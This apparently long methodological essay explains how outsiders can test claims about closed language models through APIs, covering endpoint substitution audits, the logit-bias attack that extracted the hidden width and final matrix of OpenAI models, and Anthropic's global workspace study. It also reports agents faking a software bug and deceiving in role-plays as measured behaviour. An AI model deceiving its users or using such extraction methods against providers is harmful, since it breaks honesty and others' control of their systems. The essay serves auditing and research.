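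They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed. For one of its models, the replies were about as far from the real model's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that would alter the replies. One was Together AI, which passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

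Suppose a tester starts with a q of 0.1 and runs a test with these error rates. If the endpoint passes, q falls to about 0.03 and the ratio of 9 in the earlier example rises to about 14. If the test flags the endpoint, q rises to about 0.63 and the ratio falls to 1.9. The ratio may not need to fall that far, because a quantized copy probably still runs the same algorithm. Her q should cover only the differences that could matter to the claim.

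Nobody outside the provider has reference weights for a closed model. Gao and colleagues suggest using the endpoint's own earlier replies as the reference, which can show that the model has changed but not that it was the right one to begin with. A tester who does this before and after her experiment would still catch an update in between. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers a cheaper method for frequent checks. It looks for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the replies, and it needs about a thirtieth of the budget of the next best text-only method.

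Providers can honestly serve the same model in slightly different ways, which a sensitive test might mistake for substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this variation. It kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints and detected 10 percent substitution with a few hundred requests. The method scores each reply on the auditor's own hardware, so it probably needs a copy of the model too.

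Resellers deserve a higher q than official APIs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, replies from both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on two benchmarks. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried.

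*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) surveys this literature and reports mixed results. One method can distinguish among 42 language model versions with over 95 percent accuracy, using eight queries. But another team, assuming the provider might try to deceive the auditor, concluded that no software-only method was reliable against subtle substitutions. A q of a few percent seems to me a reasonable illustration for an official API whose provider has no special reason to cheat on this test, but only if the tester has fixed the exact model version and checked for changes.

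### Models that have read about the experiment

A test through the correct endpoint can still mislead if the model's training text described the claim. A model trained after Anthropic published the `@@` experiment could have seen text saying that `@@` disturbs its predecessors' judgments of length, and could answer as that text predicts. This possibility belongs with the rival mechanisms rather than in q, because the right model is answering but its answer comes from the training text instead of the claimed mechanism.

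The risk is greatest when the tester asks a model to describe its own workings. A newer model trained on a paper about Claude may repeat the paper's account whether or not that account is true of the newer model. The tester can use a model trained before the paper appeared, if one is still available. Otherwise, she should predict something the paper doesn't mention, such as the points of indifference in the test with two lines.

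### The width of OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the hidden width of several closed models from their outputs. Hidden width is how many numbers a model uses to represent its state just before it scores the possible next tokens. This finding is simpler than any of the mechanism claims so far, but it is the best example of outsiders learning about a closed model's internals in this way.

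A model of width h multiplies those h numbers by a fixed matrix W to get logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary has far more than h tokens (GPT-4's has about 100,000), so the model can't vary all the logits independently. If the width were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, each set of logits would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. In the same way, a model of width 1,024 can only produce logits within a 1,024-dimensional space.

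The researchers sent a model more than h random prompts and put the logits in a table Q with one column per prompt. Because Q = W × H, where H contains the hidden states, Q has at most h independent directions, and normally exactly h. Rounding errors add slight variation in other directions, so they sorted the directions by size and looked for the sharpest drop.

This prediction is very risky because nearly every other width would give a different number. A model 2,048 wide would normally keep producing new directions after the 1,024th, while a model 512 wide would have stopped long before. The prediction also requires no assumptions about what the model had learned, since the limit follows from the design of its last layer.

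They first checked the method on open models whose widths they knew.

| Model | True width | Width inferred from the logits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The method's one clear miss was on GPT-2 Small, because the model has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The method therefore measures how many dimensions the outputs use, and the true width could be larger.

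No production API returned all the logits. Some, including OpenAI's, returned the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers could recover all the logits by raising different tokens into the top few. They extracted the final matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

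The researchers, one of whom was an OpenAI employee, got OpenAI's approval before extracting the matrices and worked with the company to confirm that the method was effective. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive, so an outsider may no longer be able to repeat this test on a newer model.

Suppose that finding exactly 1,024 directions has a probability of 0.9 if that is ada's width and 0.001 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 900. If q is 0.1 and one substitute in twenty would also show 1,024 directions, the ratio falls to about 140, which is still very strong evidence. OpenAI's involvement makes a q that large hard to justify. An accident like GPT-2 Small's is also unlikely to explain the result, because 1,024 and 2,048 are powers of two, which designers often choose, and an accidental figure would rarely be one.

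Carlini and colleagues also proved a limit that recalls Anderson's argument about mental images. They recovered W only up to an unknown invertible matrix G, because a model with the matrix W × G and hidden states G⁻¹ times the original ones would give the same logits. Many combinations of weights and hidden states therefore fit the outputs, but they all have the same width. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) adds that the number of dimensions can overstate how much independent information the hidden states contain, because a model may pass the information through a narrower layer and then spread it out along a curved surface.

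The width is a property of one component, and knowing it reveals little about how the model uses that component. The addition accounts and the counting claim were about procedures, and no comparable theorem specifies which outputs each procedure must produce.

### The claim that Claude has a global workspace

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain has many specialized processors that work in parallel, and people become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that most of the processors can read. Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models have developed something with a similar function. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

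They first found a direction in the model's internal activity for each token in the vocabulary. On average over a thousand prompts, each direction makes the model more likely to say its token, now or later. The J-space is their name for the set of states that combine a few of these directions. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. They claim that the model nevertheless uses it for reporting, silent reasoning and putting one piece of information to many uses, while routine processing mostly bypasses it.

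The main evidence comes from changing the J-space. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active even though the word never appears. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, these replacements produced the corresponding answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

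When the model continued a wrapped text, no character count appeared in the J-space, and replacing any counts there did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long a line was, the count appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model uses similar information in both tasks but apparently needs the J-space only to report the line's length.

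### What the workspace claim predicts about behavior

The paper derives what it calls a strong prediction. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted.

To test this, the researchers took ten thousand partly finished tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles. They trained it only on the reflections, and later tests did not ask it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in tasks where an agent had faked a software bug, and its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05 in role-plays with a hidden deceptive instruction.

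These effects are large, but the workspace claim isn't the only explanation. Training on thousands of passages about honesty might make a model more honest whatever its internal organization. The paper relates the result to out-of-context reasoning, in which a model applies something from its training text to inputs that don't mention it, and a model could do that without a workspace.

Suppose the improvement has a probability of 0.85 under the workspace claim, 0.8 under both general honesty training and out-of-context reasoning, and 0.5 under the catch-all. If these three rivals have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average probability under them is 0.71, and the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Training another model on the same principles written as ordinary essays, rather than as answers to an interruption, would help distinguish the accounts.

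An internal test supports the claim better. When the researchers suppressed 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection, the trained model's dishonesty score rose from 0.07 to 0.22, almost back to its level before training, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. The result for deception is less clear because the untrained model also got worse, from 0.38 to 0.48, while the trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23. An API user couldn't run either test, or repeat the training unless the provider allowed it.

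The theory also predicts interference between tasks. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory for the human brain, point out that a limited workspace should make it hard to think about two things at once (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). After they suggested this, the Anthropic researchers found that holding a concept in mind made the model only moderately worse at silent arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache consider it unclear whether the limit resembles the human one.

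Interference measured through text alone would be hard to interpret. Extra instructions might distract even a model with no workspace, and any distraction might hurt performance more on harder tasks. Predicting that performance will drop when the model has two tasks is therefore about as safe as predicting that it will drop on longer inputs.

The line-breaking result suggests a riskier version. The tester could have the model either continue a wrapped text or report the length of a line, each with and without a sum to work out silently at the same time. She would then ask for the sum to check that the model had attempted it. If the workspace claim is right, the sum should interfere much more with reporting the length than with breaking the line. Before adding the sum, she should adjust the difficulty so that the model does equally well on both tasks. Otherwise, the sum might interfere more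 with one task just because that task is harder.

Suppose the model succeeds 80 percent of the time at both tasks without the sum. With the sum, the workspace claim predicts 60 percent for reporting and 80 percent for line breaking, while general distraction predicts 70 percent for both. If the workspace claim is true, each pair of questions, one from each task, provides about 0.048 nats of evidence on average, so the tester would need about 62 pairs to reach a likelihood ratio of 20. These figures are invented, and she would need a pilot study to set realistic ones.

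Even a clear success would leave an important rival explanation. The model might report lengths and do sums with two circuits that happen to share some components, without any workspace that serves other tasks, and it would show the same interference. The tester could reduce this rival's likelihood by replacing the sum with very different tasks, such as planning a rhyme, since reporting lengths should interfere with all of them if the workspace is general. But no set of answers could show that the shared resource is the J-space, because the researchers define it by directions in the model's activity.

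Outsiders don't appear to have published an API-only test of the workspace claim on Claude. The outside checks so far have used other models' internals. Anthropic's introduction to the commentaries says that Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications make it more plausible that the method works and that such structure is common, but they don't test the claim about Claude.

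The reviewers also disagree about how much the claim covers. In the same collection, researchers at Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, call the work highly significant but doubt part of the case for a global workspace. In the traditional theory, the workspace coordinates separate modules, and the paper doesn't show that Claude has such modules. A tester should therefore say whether she is testing the full analogy with the brain or only the narrower claim that some representations have a privileged role in reports and reasoning.

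### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, as through an API. This is clearly right for claims about components, as the study of sign-matching heads showed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Black-box audits provide evidence about the actual system rather than documents describing it, are easy to repeat, and carry fewer risks than handing over the weights. The paper also considers when auditors need more access, so it doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues as directly as the titles suggest.

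The paper lists as one advantage that black-box audits don't depend on the system's inner workings. This helps an auditor check whether a model gives dangerous advice, since the harm is the same whatever mechanism produces it, but it is a disadvantage when testing a claim about the mechanism. The paper's claim that the results will match how the system behaves in practice is also too strong, because the auditor's endpoint and the public's may serve different versions of the model.

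Behavioral checks by outsiders still have value that a laboratory can't supply itself, because outsiders have no attachment to the claim, may think of different rival explanations, and can publish a failure. Dehaene and Naccache's part in the workspace study suggests a practical compromise in which outsiders propose predictions before anyone knows the results and the laboratory runs the experiments that need the model's weights. Readers would still have to trust the laboratory to report what it found, so outsiders should publish their predictions beforehand.

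### Questions to ask about a reported success

The order of the following questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, if every rival explanation predicted the same result, there is no need to examine the API endpoint.

1. **Which part of the claim could affect the outputs?** Anything that could differ without changing an answer, such as the choice of attention heads, gets no support of its own.
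2. **Does that part imply the result?** If it does so only with further assumptions, how probable are they for these inputs?
3. **How probable was the result under the rivals?** The answer should include an allowance for mechanisms that nobody has listed.
4. **Who chose the prediction, when, and from how many?** A success that a team picked from many attempts may be worth almost nothing.
5. **Did the right model produce the outputs?** The tester should give a value for q and say how she checked it, and should consider whether the model had read about the claim.
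6. **Has anyone confirmed the result by another route?** A repeat through the same API checks for luck, while a test of the internals can rule out rivals that the first test couldn't.

Carlini and colleagues' result does well on all six questions. The width limits the outputs directly, and the prediction follows from the model's design with hardly any further assumptions. Almost every other width predicts a different number. The researchers derived the method mathematically and checked it on six open models, which left them little room to select a flattering result. OpenAI's cooperation removes most of the doubt about the endpoint and provides a second way to check the width. The main reservation concerns the first question, because the outputs reveal only the dimensions that the model uses.

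The behavioral evidence for the workspace claim fails mainly on the third question. Reflection training made the model more honest, as the claim implied, and there is little doubt about the endpoint because the researchers tested their own model. But the most likely rival explanations also predict more honesty, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 however small q is. On the first question, such a result couldn't support claims about the J-space itself.

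The workspace claim does better on the sixth question because the replacement and ablation experiments tested it by changing the model's internals. Those experiments should get the most weight, though independent researchers have so far repeated only some of them, and on other models. The interference test could strengthen the behavioral evidence if someone registers the expected pattern beforehand and runs the test on a model that was not trained on the paper.
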